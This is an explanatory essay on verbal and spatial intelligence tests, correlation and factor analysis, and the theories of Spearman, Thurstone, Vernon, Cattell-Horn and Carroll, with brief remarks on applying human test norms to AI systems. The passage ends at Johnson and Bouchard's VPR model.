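# Verbal and Spatial Intelligence, and What Language Tests Show About AI Systems

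## Verbal tests, spatial tests and the statistics that compare them

Verbal ability is skill at tasks that use words, such as defining a word, reasoning about statements, reading and recalling knowledge. Spatial ability is skill at perceiving, imagining and transforming shapes, positions and viewpoints, as when someone works out whether a sofa will fit round the bend in a staircase. Psychologists have tested both for about a century and still disagree about how separate they are. The disagreement matters when people use a score on one kind of test to judge another kind of ability. Universities admit students largely on written examinations, and AI developers have reported much of their progress through text-based tests. Both practices raise the question of what a person's or machine's high score on a verbal test shows about abilities the test doesn't measure.

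People who do well on verbal tests tend to do well on spatial tests too, though there are many exceptions. Psychologists use a few statistical ideas to describe how strong this tendency is, and those ideas are easier to follow alongside the test items.

### Five kinds of item

The simplest verbal item is a vocabulary question. The examinee sees a word, say "reluctant", and either defines it or picks the nearest synonym from four or five choices. French, Ekstrom and Price (1963) collected standard tests of this sort in their *Manual for Kit of Reference Tests for Cognitive Factors* so that researchers could compare results. They preferred vocabulary to grammar as a marker of verbal ability because vocabulary tests were easier to write and depended less on other skills. They defined verbal ability narrowly, as understanding English. One study they cite tested people who spoke varying amounts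 of English and Tagalog, and found a separate verbal ability for each language. A vocabulary score therefore depends heavily on what someone has had the chance to learn. Psychologists call such accumulated knowledge and skill crystallized intelligence, and contrast it with fluid intelligence, which is reasoning on unfamiliar problems.

A similarities item depends more on reasoning. The examiner might ask how a kite and an airplane are alike. Both words are easy, but the test-taker has to find a category that covers them. A high verbal score therefore usually reflects some reasoning as well as a large vocabulary.

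In mental rotation, the best-known spatial task, the examinee looks at two drawings of solid objects and decides whether they show the same shape from different angles. Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, used objects made of ten cubes joined face to face into a bent arm with three right-angled elbows. Eight adults each judged 1,600 pairs. In half of the pairs, one object was a rotated copy of the other. In the rest, it was a rotated mirror image, so nobody could answer by spotting a feature that only one object had. People took about one second when the two drawings had the same orientation and between four and six seconds when the objects were 180 degrees apart. The time rose linearly with the angle between them, which implies a rotation speed of roughly 60 degrees a second, and turning an object in depth took no longer than turning the flat picture.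 All eight reported that they imagined one object rotating until it lined up with the other. Shepard and Metzler cautioned against relying on such reports, but the linear rise is what one would expect if they were accurate.

In a paper-folding item, a row of drawings shows a square sheet being folded two or three times and then punched with a hole. The examinee chooses which of five drawings shows the sheet unfolded. A sheet folded in half twice and punched through all its layers has four holes, and the difficulty is in seeing where they will be. French and colleagues classified this test under visualization, the ability to transform an image into another arrangement. They put rotation tests done at speed in a related category, spatial orientation, and admitted that the boundary was often unclear. Spatial ability is probably a family of related skills, and tests of it do not all measure quite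 the same one.

The fifth kind, matrix reasoning, causes most of the confusion. The best-known version is Raven's Progressive Matrices. Each problem is a three-by-three grid of figures with the bottom-right one missing, and the examinee picks the missing figure from eight options. *What One Intelligence Test Measures* (Carpenter, Just and Shell, 1990) works through an easy one. Each row contains a diamond, a triangle and a square, along with one dark, one striped and one clear set of lines. The lines point the same way within a row but change direction from row to row. The last row already has its triangle and its diamond, so the answer must contain a square, and the other two rules fix the lines as dark and oblique. Some of the wrong options satisfy one rule and break the others, so a person who stops after the first rule may pick one of them.

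To solve that problem, the examinee must see the shapes correctly, find the rules and keep track of them, but doesn't have to mentally turn or fold anything. Carpenter and colleagues recorded students' eye movements and spoken reasoning, then wrote two computer programs, one that performed like the median student in their sample and one that performed like the best. The better program could find more abstract relations and manage a larger set of goals in working memory, neither of which is a spatial skill. Some problems do have a spatial side. The first several in the practice set can be solved by continuing a line by eye, and a row of arrows pointing to twelve, four and eight o'clock can be read either as three separate values or as a steady turn of 120 degrees.

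A study of test scores that Carpenter and colleagues describe found the same pattern. Marshalek, Lohman and Snow gave a range of tests to 241 high-school students and mapped them so that tests with similar results lay close together. Simple tests sat near the edge, in separate verbal, numerical and spatial clusters. The Raven matrix test sat in the middle with other complex reasoning tests, which correlated highly with one another whatever their content. Matrix tests are therefore nonverbal but not purely spatial. Anyone who treats a matrix score as a measure of spatial ability will sometimes credit a good reasoner with a skill at rotation that the test didn't measure. A low score can also be mistaken for poor reasoning when a person or machine has mainly misread the picture.

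### The Wechsler scale

Clinicians rarely give one test alone, and the battery they use most for adults is the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale. Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024) gave most of its fourth edition to AI systems and describe its parts in *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*. The Verbal Comprehension Index combines tests of similarities, vocabulary, general knowledge and common sense. The Working Memory Index draws on tasks such as repeating digits forwards and backwards or doing mental arithmetic. Another index covers processing speed.

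The Perceptual Reasoning Index mixes different kinds of task. Examinees copy designs with coloured blocks, choose pieces that fit together into a picture, spot what is missing from a scene, and complete matrices. In Figure Weights, they pick the shapes that will balance a pair of scales, which is close to algebra with pictures in place of letters.

Each index has separate norms by age, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. About two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and roughly 98% score below 130.

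The fifth edition, published in 2024, splits up the fourth edition's mixed perceptual index. *Measure more with WAIS-5*, an overview from the publisher, Pearson, lists a Visual Spatial index made up of the block designs and picture puzzles, and a Fluid Reasoning index that includes matrices and Figure Weights. Arithmetic has also moved into Fluid Reasoning. A fourth-edition "perceptual" score and a fifth-edition "visual spatial" score are therefore different measurements, and comparing a person or a machine across the two editions requires looking at the subtests.

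### Correlation and the positive manifold

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together across a group. Each score is first expressed as its distance from the group's mean on that test, in standard deviations. The correlation is the average, across everyone, of the product of each person's two distances. It ranges from -1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means that one score determines the other exactly.

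Correlations between mental tests are nearly always positive, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts the average correlation across a wide range of human tests at about .45 to .50. The pattern extends to schoolwork. *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations* (Niileksela, Hajovsky and colleagues, 2026) pooled more than 47,000 correlations from the manuals of 122 published batteries and found that fluid reasoning and acquired knowledge were two of the most consistent predictors of mathematical skill. An earlier meta-analysis of children and adolescents, summarized in the same paper, found that language skills and spatial ability both correlated moderately with mathematics, mostly between .25 and .50.

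*g versus c*, a comparison of the intelligence of individuals and groups, points out that large archives of test data contain many low, zero and even negative correlations. It suggests that test makers should drop the items responsible from the next edition. That is reasonable, but it means that the items in published batteries have been selected, so these batteries will show a neater positive manifold than a random collection of mental tests would.

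If a verbal test and a spatial test correlate at .50, and the scores follow the usual bell curve, people who score 130 on the verbal test will average 115 on the spatial test, half as far above the mean of 100. Their spatial scores will have a standard deviation of 13, so about one in eight of them will score below 100. For people, and for this pair of tests, a high verbal score makes a good spatial score likely but is weak evidence of an outstanding one.

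### Factors, loadings and hierarchies

A table of correlations for fifteen tests has 105 entries, which factor analysis condenses. The analyst assumes that a few unmeasured variables, called factors, influence the scores, and estimates how strongly each test relates to each factor. The correlation between a test and a factor is the test's loading on that factor. The square of the loading is the share of the test's variance (the spread of scores across people) that the factor explains, so a factor explains 36% of the variance of a test that loads .60 on it. If two tests share only one factor, their correlation equals the product of their loadings on it.

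The general factor, or *g*, summarizes what all the tests in a battery have in common, while a group factor is shared by only some of them, such as the verbal tests. Nearly every modern account allows for both. The psychologist Charles Spearman originally proposed a single general ability, and L. L. Thurstone proposed seven specific ones. *Aligning Predictor-Criterion Bandwidths*, a paper on predicting performance from specific abilities, describes a consensus that now combines the two views. According to the paper, it remains open whether *g* is merely broader than the group factors or stands above them in a hierarchy.

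The two possibilities correspond to two ways of drawing the hierarchy. In a higher-order model, *g* is at the top, the group factors are below it, and the tests are below the group factors, so a spelling test reflects *g* only through verbal ability. In a bifactor model, each test is linked directly to both *g* and its group factor, and neither factor acts through the other.

### Six tests, worked through

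Suppose a very large group of people takes six tests, three verbal and three spatial. Any two verbal tests correlate .64, as do any two spatial tests, and any verbal test correlates .36 with any spatial one. These numbers are made up, but the average correlation across all 15 pairs of tests, .47, is in the range that Ilić and Gignac give for real tests.

If one verbal factor accounts for everything the verbal tests share, each verbal test must load .80 on it, since two verbal tests correlate .64 and .80 × .80 = .64. The same is true of the spatial tests. A verbal test and a spatial test can then correlate only because the two factors do, so their correlation of .36 equals .80 × .80 × (correlation between the factors). The two factors therefore correlate .36/.64, or .56. This is higher than .36 because each test has variance of its own, which lowers its correlations with other tests. Adding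 up the three verbal scores and the three spatial scores reduces this effect, and the two totals correlate .47.

If *g* accounts for the correlation between the two group factors and relates to both equally, each group factor loads .75 on it (.75 × .75 = .56). Each test's loading on *g* is then .80 × .75 = .60, so *g* explains 36% of the variance in every test. The group factor explains 64% in total, including the 36% from *g*, so 28% is purely verbal or purely spatial. The remaining 36% is specific to the individual test or due to measurement error.

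A simpler technique, principal component analysis, uses no theory and finds the weighted sum of all six scores that captures the most variance. This sum, the first component, accounts for 1 + (2 × .64) + (3 × .36) = 3.36 of the 6 units of variance, or 56%. The second component, which contrasts the verbal tests with the spatial ones, accounts for 1 + (2 × .64) - (3 × .36) = 1.20 units, or 20%. The other four components account for 6% each.

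Someone who believes in general intelligence can point to the 56%, while someone who thinks verbal and spatial ability are separate can point to the 20%, or to the .56 correlation between the two factors, which would be near 1 if there were a single ability. Both read the table correctly, but the size of the first component can't decide between them. Imagine a second battery in which all fifteen correlations equal .472, the exact average of the first battery. It has no verbal-spatial split, yet its first component also takes 56% of the variance. In a large battery, the first component's share of the variance roughly equals the average correlation. This is also why the share Ilić and Gignac report for human *g*, 40 to 50% of the variance, is so close to the average correlation they report.

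### Why the numbers do not pick a structure

Factor analysis also allows rotation, which changes the loadings but not the correlations they reproduce. Two factors are like two axes drawn on a map. Turning the axes changes each place's coordinates but not the distances between places. Before rounding, each description below yields correlations of exactly .64 between tests of the same kind and .36 between tests of different kinds.

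| Description of the six tests | Each verbal test loads | Each spatial test loads | Average variance explained by a general factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two factors that correlate .56 | .80 on verbal | .80 on spatial | none in the model |
| Two uncorrelated factors | .76 on one, .24 on the other | .24 on one, .76 on the other | none in the model |
| A general factor and a verbal-against-spatial contrast | .71 and +.37 | .71 and -.37 | 50% |
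| *g* and two group factors, linked to *g* equally | .60 on *g*, .53 on verbal | .60 on *g*, .53 on spatial | 36% |
| *g* identical with verbal ability, plus a spatial factor | .80 on *g* | .45 on *g*, .66 on spatial | 42% |

The last row is a problem because, with only two group factors, the correlations determine the product of the factors' links to *g* but not each link. Links of .75 for both factors fit, but so do links of 1.00 for verbal and .56 for spatial, which would make verbal ability identical to general ability. Adding a third kind of test, perhaps numerical, would narrow the options. Without one, an analyst who prefers the fourth row does so for its symmetry or on theoretical grounds.

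The choice of tests matters at least as much. If three more verbal tests are added to the example, with the same correlations as before, the verbal tests' loadings on the first component rise from .75 to .80 and the spatial tests' loadings fall to .63, although nobody's abilities have changed. A battery with no spatial tests cannot reveal a spatial factor. How tests group also depends on which ones are included. *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings*, a review of intelligence and learning, notes that tests correlate more highly when they share a content (verbal, numerical or spatial) and also when they share an operation such as memorizing or reasoning. A battery of verbal memory, verbal reasoning, spatial memory and spatial reasoning could therefore split by content or by operation. French and colleagues acknowledged that the choice of tests affects the factors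 found. Their committees chose tests to be as pure as possible for each of 24 factors, and they expected those factors to ordinarily appear when the kit was used.

The higher-order model is a special case of the bifactor model. It requires every test within a group to have the same ratio of *g* loading to group loading. The six-test example was built to follow that rule, so the two models coincide there, but real batteries often break it. *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model* (Cucina and Byle, 2017) compared the two on 31 batteries and more than 1.7 million test takers, and the bifactor model fit the data better in over 90% of comparisons.

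That result is lopsided, but the comparison favors the bifactor model because it is more flexible, and the usual penalties for flexibility do not fully remove this advantage. In simulations by Morgan and colleagues, which Cucina and Byle discuss, the bifactor model fit better between 64% and 83% of the time on data that a higher-order model had generated. Cucina and Byle reply that such a bias would not make it fit better nearly every time, which holds if the bias in real data is about as large as in those simulations. But the simulations left out the small stray links between individual tests that other critics, Murray and Johnson, had blamed for the bifactor model's success, and adding more datasets does not help if they all share the same distortion. However, a study by Golay and colleagues allowed for stray links in advance and still found that the bifactor model fit better. On balance,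 it looks like the better description of most batteries, but good fit does not show whether *g* acts on test scores directly or through verbal and spatial abilities.

### Differences between people

Factors come from variation across people, which limits what they can reveal about any one mind. Arm length and leg length correlate strongly in adults, so a factor analysis of body measurements would produce a large general factor of size, even though arms and legs are separate body parts. Conversely, if everyone could rotate shapes equally well, rotation tests would show no variance and no spatial factor would appear, even though every brain could rotate shapes. A group factor therefore shows that people differ in a patterned way, but not whether a distinct mental mechanism underlies the pattern. French and colleagues called their factors abilities only for convenience, adding that their work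 had revealed "nothing either to favor or to deny" that reading.

The same limit applies to prediction. Predicting a spatial score of about 115 from a verbal score of 130 relies on a correlation measured in people, who share a biology and mostly grow up handling objects as well as talking about them. The prediction is reasonable for another person from that population, but human correlations cannot be used to estimate an AI system's spatial ability from its verbal score, which would require scores from AI systems themselves.

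## The view that one general ability underlies both

People who score well on verbal tests tend to score well on spatial tests too. The oldest explanation, which Charles Spearman proposed in 1904, is that both draw on a single general ability, called *g*. Test scores turned out to have more structure than his theory allowed, and today's defenders of *g* make a more modest claim based on much better data.

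### Spearman's school marks

Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, studied 123 people: children at a village school in Berkshire, boys at a select preparatory school, and 26 adults. Depending on the group, they judged which of two tones was higher, which of two weights was heavier or which of two cards was darker. He compared the results with school marks, teachers' ratings and, in the village, the two oldest children's opinions of which schoolmates had common sense.

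The preparatory school gave him these correlations:

| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | .83 | .78 | .70 | .66 | .63 |
| French | | .67 | .67 | .65 | .57 |
| English | | | .64 | .54 | .51 |
| Mathematics | | | | .45 | .51 |
| Pitch | | | | | .40 |

The correlations in the table shrink almost everywhere as one moves right or down. Spearman called this pattern a hierarchy and explained it with what became the two-factor theory, in which every score has a part that depends on a general factor, *g*, and a part specific to that activity, *s*. Activities differ in how much they depend on *g*. After correcting for measurement error, he put the correlation with general intelligence at .99 for classics, .86 for mathematics, .70 for music and .44 for judging weights.

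The theory makes a prediction that anyone can check without knowing the loadings. Take four tests whose loadings on *g* are a, b, p and q. If *g* is all they share, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings, and so

(a × p) × (b × q) = (a × q) × (b × p).

Each bracket is an observable correlation, so one product of two correlations must equal another. In *The Abilities of Man*, Spearman (1927) later called this the tetrad equation and the gap between the two products the tetrad difference. Four tests can be paired off in three ways, and all three products should agree. For classics, French, English and music, the products are .83 × .51 = .42, .78 × .57 = .44 and .63 × .67 = .42.

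Some of this very close fit must be luck, because the pitch and music columns rest on the 22 boys who took music lessons. In a sample that small, a correlation of .5 has a standard error of about .16. Spearman also claimed too much for his method. In the village school, the ratings of intelligence correlated .38 on average with the sensory tests. He corrected this for measurement error, got 1.01, which is above the maximum possible correlation of 1, and concluded that general intelligence and general sensory discrimination were the same thing. By 1927 he had largely abandoned that view and wrote that *g* plays a comparatively small part in telling tones or lengths apart.

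For the question of verbal and spatial ability, the 1904 data have a plainer defect, which is that none of the measures was spatial.

Spearman defined *g* only as whatever the tests that fit the equation have in common, and compared this to betting on a card from its back without seeing its face. He guessed that *g* is a kind of mental energy that drives many separate engines, one for each *s*. Others have explained the same correlations without any general ability.

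### How group factors changed the theory

In the strict theory, two tests have nothing in common apart from *g*. Spearman knew of exceptions from the start. What the two Latin subjects at the preparatory school, grammar and translation, had in common correlated only .86 with what French prose and French dictation had in common, so about a quarter of what each pair shared was specific to that language. By 1927 he had added other cases, such as crossing out every *a* on a page and crossing out every *e*, or memorizing syllables and memorizing numbers. He called these overlaps group factors and thought them surprisingly rare.

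Spearman counted two tests as different enough for his theory to apply as long as the tetrad equation held. This makes the theory too hard to refute, because any failure of the equation can be attributed to overlap between the tests. People can still dispute how common and how broad the overlaps are.

The six made-up tests from the previous section correlate .64 within a kind and .36 across kinds. For two tests of each kind, the tetrad difference is .64 × .64 - .36 × .36 = .28, whereas the strict theory predicts zero. For three verbal tests and one spatial test, every product is .64 × .36, so the difference is exactly zero. A researcher who includes only one spatial test will therefore find that the strict theory fits perfectly, even though the battery has a verbal factor. The strict theory failed once psychologists such as Thurstone gave several tests of each kind.

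Defenders of a single general ability placed *g* above group factors such as verbal and spatial ability to account for the correlations between them. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004), the opening article in a *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* section marking the centenary of Spearman's paper, describes a wide consensus on such a hierarchy. It also states that specific abilities improve long-range predictions. Spearman's original theory gave no reason to expect this of an ability as broad as verbal ability.

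### The same *g* from three batteries

A general factor could still be an accident of which tests someone chose. If so, a battery heavy on words and a battery heavy on shapes should produce different general factors. Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004), in *Just one g*, tested this on 436 adults aged 18 to 79, most of them twins who had grown up apart, or the twins' spouses and relatives. During a week of assessments they took 42 tests from three batteries:

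- The Comprehensive Ability Battery (14 tests) leans towards inductive reasoning and verbal knowledge.
- The Hawaii Battery (17 tests, including Raven's matrices) leans towards nonverbal reasoning and patterns.
- The original Wechsler scale of 1955 (11 tests) is fairly balanced.

Johnson and colleagues derived group factors separately for each battery, and the results differed a good deal. They found no distinct spatial factor in the Comprehensive battery and no distinct factor for verbal knowledge in the Hawaii one. They then added a *g* above each set of group factors and estimated the correlations among the three *g*s, which were .99, .99 and 1.00. A model with one *g* for all three batteries fit about as well as a model with three. When they removed the group factors and kept only *g*, the fit became much worse. So the data support a single general factor but rule out the theory that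 it is the only factor.

If two researchers weight the same scores differently, their totals will correlate almost perfectly for purely mathematical reasons. Johnson and colleagues discount an earlier result of .93 to .999 on those grounds, but the objection doesn't apply to their own result because the three batteries they compared contained different tests. However, the designers of all three batteries were trying to cover a wide range of abilities. The result shows that broad batteries converge on the same *g*, but a battery made up only of verbal tests might not.

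### Reasoning, vocabulary and *g*

In the 1980s, the Swedish psychologist Jan-Eric Gustafsson fitted a hierarchical model to schoolchildren's test scores and found that the fluid reasoning factor loaded about 1.00 on *g*, which made the two statistically indistinguishable. One psychological interpretation is that general ability is the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, and that people build up knowledge by using it.

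The three batteries support this only in part. The group factor closest to *g* was numerical reasoning in the Comprehensive battery (a loading of .98), pattern recognition in the Hawaii battery (.88) and verbal comprehension in the Wechsler (.88). *g* stayed the same across the batteries, but the group factor closest to it changed with the tests included, so Gustafsson's result may depend more on the choice of battery than Johnson's "just one g" result does.

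The loadings of individual tests were more surprising. Many psychologists regard Raven's matrices as the best single measure of *g*, but vocabulary did better:

| Test | Loading on *g* | Share of variance that *g* explains |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary (three versions) | .81 to .82 | 66 to 67% |
| Paper folding | .68 | 46% |
| Raven's matrices | .67 | 45% |
| Block design | .62 | 38% |
| Mental rotation | .48 | 23% |
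| Card rotations | .44 | 19% |

Raven's test may have done worse because participants saw it on slides and without a time limit. The loadings may also all be a little high, because IQs in this sample varied more than usual (a standard deviation of 19.8), and wider variation raises correlations. Neither point would explain why vocabulary's loading was so much higher than rotation's.

Arthur Jensen, the American psychologist who did most to revive Spearman's theory, argued that a vocabulary score reflects a great deal of past reasoning, even though the test looks like one of schooling and its questions require no reasoning. People learn few of their words from definitions. They meet a word in a sentence, guess at its meaning, and refine the guess the next time they meet it. Someone who infers well learns more from the same conversations and books, and after twenty years the difference is large.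 A result from the Hawaii Battery fits this explanation. The battery had few other verbal tests for vocabulary to group with, and vocabulary ended up in the same factor as Raven's matrices and a test of working out family relationships.

This is the main reason to trust verbal tests in people, though it holds only among people with roughly similar exposure to the language.

### The indifference of the indicator

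Spearman's principle of the indifference of the indicator holds that, for measuring general ability (*g*), "any test will do just as well as any other", provided that it correlates equally well with *g*. The content of the test hardly matters, so even ridiculous stunts would serve.

Spearman had some evidence on words and pictures. Stockton had found that verbal tests correlated better with the Stanford-Binet intelligence scale than tests with pictures and shapes did, with vocabulary highest at .75. Spearman replied that nobody had matched the two sets for difficulty. Another weakness is that the Stanford-Binet is mostly verbal, so it favours verbal tests. Davey matched the sets by giving 243 children four verbal tests, including analogies and sentence completion, and a pictorial version of each in the same form. Both sets were then compared with a verbal and a pictorial reference measure.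 The verbal tests correlated .34 with each measure, while the pictorial tests correlated .32 with the verbal measure and .31 with the pictorial one.

If verbal and pictorial thinking were separate abilities, each set of tests should have correlated more strongly with its own criterion, but neither did to any real extent. However, the correlations are low, and pictorial analogies, like matrix problems, mainly test reasoning rather than spatial ability. Davey's result therefore supports the claim that it makes little difference whether a test uses words or pictures, which is narrower than the claim that it makes little difference whether a test measures verbal or spatial ability.

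Spearman's proviso also matters here, because vocabulary and mental rotation do not correlate equally well with *g* and so are not interchangeable as measures of it. If *g* were the only thing linking them, their correlation would be .81 × .48 = .39, and people who score 130 on vocabulary would average about 112 on mental rotation. For paper folding, the correlation would be .55 and the average about 117. So even someone who fully accepts *g* has reason to expect people with excellent vocabularies to be only modestly better than average at rotation.

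Spearman's account of why intelligence tests work has a similar problem. He thought that throwing miscellaneous tests into one "hotchpot" looked unscientific but was effective, because the specific parts tend to cancel out and leave *g*. If ten tests each load .60 on *g* and share nothing else, their total does correlate .92 with *g*. But ten verbal tests from the previous section's example, which also load .60 on *g*, share a verbal factor that doesn't cancel. Their total correlates only .73 with *g*, and adding more verbal tests can't raise it above .75. Lengthening a verbal examination is therefore no substitute for including other kinds of test.

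### How much *g* explains, and for whom

Human tests correlate with each other at about .45 to .50 on average, so *g* can explain only about half the variance in a typical test. Johnson and colleagues also give "perhaps half" as a fair generalization, and they warn against treating the rest as noise, because much of it recurred across test batteries.

The correlations between tests also vary in strength between groups. Spearman compared 78 ordinary children with 22 whom his contemporaries classed as mentally defective, using the same twelve tests. The average correlation was .47 in the ordinary children and .78 in the others. He suggested a law of diminishing returns, in which a mind may gain less and less from additional *g*, as a ship gains less speed from each additional ton of coal. Psychologists now call this pattern of weaker correlations at higher ability "ability differentiation".

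Twenty-two children are too few to establish that tests correlate less well among more able people, and comparing separate groups can be misleading. Spearman noticed that tests correlated less well among university students than among schoolchildren, but he also saw that universities had turned away weaker candidates. Selection narrows the range of ability, which by itself lowers the correlations.

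Modern studies avoid the problem by analysing everyone together and allowing the effect of *g* to change with its level. *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g* explains that the model includes *g* squared as well as *g*, and that a negative coefficient on the squared term means each further increase in *g* adds less to the test score. Tucker-Drob (2009), in *Differentiation of Cognitive Abilities Across the Life Span*, applied such models to 6,273 Americans aged 4 to 101 and found consistent support for ability differentiation.

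The most thorough recent study is *The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan* (2025), published in *Psychology and Aging*. Moritz Breit, a psychologist at the University of Trier, and his colleagues analysed the German samples used to set the norms for the Wechsler tests, which included 4,129 people, and combined the results across ages. They report that *g* was weaker among people of higher ability at every age, and that the effect was particularly large in young adults. According to a news report by Petrova, *Why a single IQ score may not capture your true brainpower* (2026), the effect was fairly steady through childhood and grew sharply from the middle teens to the late twenties.

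The strength of *g* also varied with age, though less regularly. Petrova describes *g* as weakening in early childhood, strengthening from about eight to early adulthood, and weakening again until about sixty, with signs that it strengthens again after that. Toffalini, Borella and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier review in which *g* explained about 40% of the variance at age 35 and about 70% at 85.

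A test with too few hard questions could distort any of these results, because the best examinees' scores bunch together near the top, which looks just like a weaker *g*. *Differentiation of cognitive abilities in the WAIS-IV at the item level* (2017) warns that methods which add up the answers into one score per test can produce spurious effects. Two large studies in different countries found the same result, which makes a pure artefact less likely, but both used nonlinear factor analysis, so they may share some of its faults.

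If the effect is real, a very high verbal score is weaker evidence of other abilities than the overall correlation suggests, especially at about the age when universities select students. Breit and his colleagues recommend that psychologists set the margin of error on an IQ score according to the person's age and ability, instead of using one margin for everyone.

A rough calculation shows how much a weakening of *g* at higher levels could matter. Suppose a verbal test and a spatial test each load .60 on *g* and share nothing else. If *g* affects scores equally at all levels, people who score 145 on the verbal test will average about 116 on the spatial one. Now suppose a one-standard-deviation increase in *g* raises scores on each test by .80 of a standard deviation for people two standard deviations below the mean in *g*, .60 for average people and .40 for people two standard deviations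 above. With these invented numbers, which assume a large change, the expected spatial score falls to about 112. Most of the drop from 145 comes from the imperfect correlation between the tests, and the weakening of *g* adds about four points.

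## The view that verbal and spatial ability are separate branches

Spearman thought group factors were rare, but hardly anyone in his day had given the same people enough spatial tests to check. Abdel Aziz El Koussy, an Egyptian psychologist who trained in London, did so in *The Visual Perception of Space* (1935). He tested 162 boys aged 11 to 13 and looked for correlations between spatial tests that were higher than *g* could explain. In the first section's six-test example, the correlation between any two spatial tests is .28 higher than *g* alone would produce.

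Some, but not all, of his spatial tests had such a surplus. He named the ability behind it K and described it as skill at forming and using visual images of space. The other tests also used shapes, but the boys could presumably reason out the answers without picturing anything.

### Thurstone's primary mental abilities

L. L. Thurstone, at the University of Chicago, extracted as many factors as the correlations seemed to require and then worked out what each one was, whereas Spearman had started from *g*. For *Primary Mental Abilities* (1938), he gave 240 student volunteers 56 tests covering vocabulary and reading, arithmetic, memory, syllogisms, and spatial tasks such as comparing drawings of cubes in different positions.

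Correlations alone can't settle how to rotate the factors, so Thurstone used a rule called simple structure, which turns the axes until each test loads on as few factors as possible. The idea is that a person shouldn't need spatial ability to define a word or vocabulary to rotate a shape. The clearest factors he found were verbal comprehension, word fluency, number, space, memory, perceptual speed and reasoning. They did not include *g*, which the rule all but excluded because a general factor loads on every test.

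Thurstone also kept his factors uncorrelated, and this was the weak point. With uncorrelated factors, the closest the six tests can come to simple structure is for each to load .76 on its own factor and .24 on the other. The .24 loadings reflect the general factor, and without them the verbal tests wouldn't correlate with the spatial tests. If the two factors are allowed to correlate, the .24 loadings fall to zero, which gives perfect simple structure, and the correlation between the factors is .56.

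Major's (2013) doctoral thesis, *Cognitive abilities, personality and interests*, describes how Spearman and Hans Eysenck raised this objection in 1939 and how Thurstone accepted it fairly quickly. When he and Thelma Thurstone analysed 60 tests taken by 710 Chicago schoolchildren in 1941, they let the factors correlate and found a general factor above them. Ian Deary points out in *The Psychologist* that Carroll's later reanalysis also found *g* in Thurstone's data. Thurstone's original volunteers had also all got into a selective university, which makes *g* look weaker than it is. Verbal and spatial ability remained separate factors, but they were correlated rather than independent.

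### Vernon's two branches

Philip Vernon, a British psychologist, combined the two traditions in 1950. His hierarchy has *g* at the top and only two broad group factors directly below it. One is v:ed, or verbal-educational ability, which covers verbal, numerical and other school skills. The other is k:m, which takes its *k* from El Koussy and covers spatial ability, perceptual and manual skills, and mechanical knowledge.

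The split therefore doesn't quite match the difference between words and pictures. Arithmetic is on the verbal side, because people who do well in one school subject tend to do well in others. The spatial side includes knowing what a carburettor does, even if the examiner asks about it in words.

Vernon thought American psychologists accepted too many narrow factors. He said that v:ed and k:m appeared in any representative battery, while the narrower factors depended on the choice of tests and the selectiveness of the sample, and often added little to predictions of success at school or work. Edward Cureton's 1968 analysis of the scores of 543 American students, done without a hierarchical method, gave Vernon some early support. Cureton's mechanical factor tended to merge with his spatial one, and his verbal-information factor was close to the one for English and mathematics. Cureton thought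 this "in striking accord" with Vernon.

### Fluid against crystallized

Raymond Cattell, a British-born psychologist who made his career in the United States, instead divided ability into "fluid" and "crystallized" according to how much a test draws on what the person has already learned. Johnson and Gottesman (2006), in *Clarifying process versus structure in human intelligence*, complain that many researchers treat "fluid" as another word for perceptual and "crystallized" as another word for verbal. The terms overlap, but the table below shows where they differ.

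| | Mainly reasoning on the spot | Mainly knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| **Words** | Analogies between familiar words | Vocabulary, general information |
| **Shapes and objects** | Matrices, paper folding | Knowledge of tools and machines |

Cattell divides ability into fluid and crystallized, while Vernon divides it into verbal and spatial. A battery made up of vocabulary and matrices can't tell the theories apart, because both theories assign the two tests to different abilities. Distinguishing them requires reasoning tests that use words or knowledge tests that use figures, and many batteries include few of either. Major makes this criticism of much of the evidence for the fluid-crystallized split. In Carroll's data, the factors that most often marked fluid ability came largely from tests with diagrams and figures, and the ones that marked crystallized ability came from tests made of words.

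Cattell's theory, unlike Vernon's, includes an account of how abilities develop. Fluid ability comes first, and people turn it into crystallized ability through schooling and experience. Among people with similar schooling, differences in fluid ability should therefore produce differences in knowledge. People with equal fluid ability but from different cultures should differ in crystallized ability. This prediction is the theoretical basis for calling many intelligence tests culturally biased.

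John Horn, Cattell's student, helped extend the scheme to eight broad abilities, including visual processing, quantitative knowledge and processing speed. Neither man accepted *g*. They expected different test batteries to produce different general factors, but the *g*s of the three batteries described in the previous section correlated almost perfectly, which is strong evidence against that view.

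The American psychologist John Carroll reintroduced *g*. In *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993) he reanalysed 461 sets of test data and arranged the results in three layers, with narrow abilities at the bottom, broad ones in the middle and *g* on top. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll or CHC model merges his scheme with Horn's. It has ten broad abilities and six more that its supporters list as tentative. The ten include visual processing, fluid reasoning, acquired knowledge, reading and writing, and short-term memory. Spatial ability, one of two branches below *g* in Vernon's model, is therefore one of many in this model, and verbal ability has no single branch of its own.

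Carroll drew on 461 datasets, but Major points out that all but two yielded three or fewer broad factors. Almost no single group of people has shown anything like ten broad abilities at once. His list of broad abilities comes from combining many partial studies, which is a reasonable way to build a catalogue but a weak way to show that they belong on the same level.

### Johnson and Bouchard's comparison

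Johnson and Bouchard (2005), in *The structure of human intelligence*, compared the theories using the same data that produced the "just one *g*" result, from 436 adults who took 42 tests. They used confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher specifies beforehand which tests load on which factors. Software then estimates the loadings and measures how much the correlations implied by them differ from the observed ones.

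Johnson and Bouchard compared the Cattell-Horn model, Carroll's three-layer model and Vernon's model, and Vernon's fit their data best. Adding a memory factor and a separate broad factor for image rotation improved the fit further. They called the revised model the verbal-perceptual-image rotation (VPR) model. It has *g* at the top, followed by verbal, perceptual and image rotation abilities, then eight narrower factors such as fluency, number and perceptual speed, with the individual tests at the bottom.

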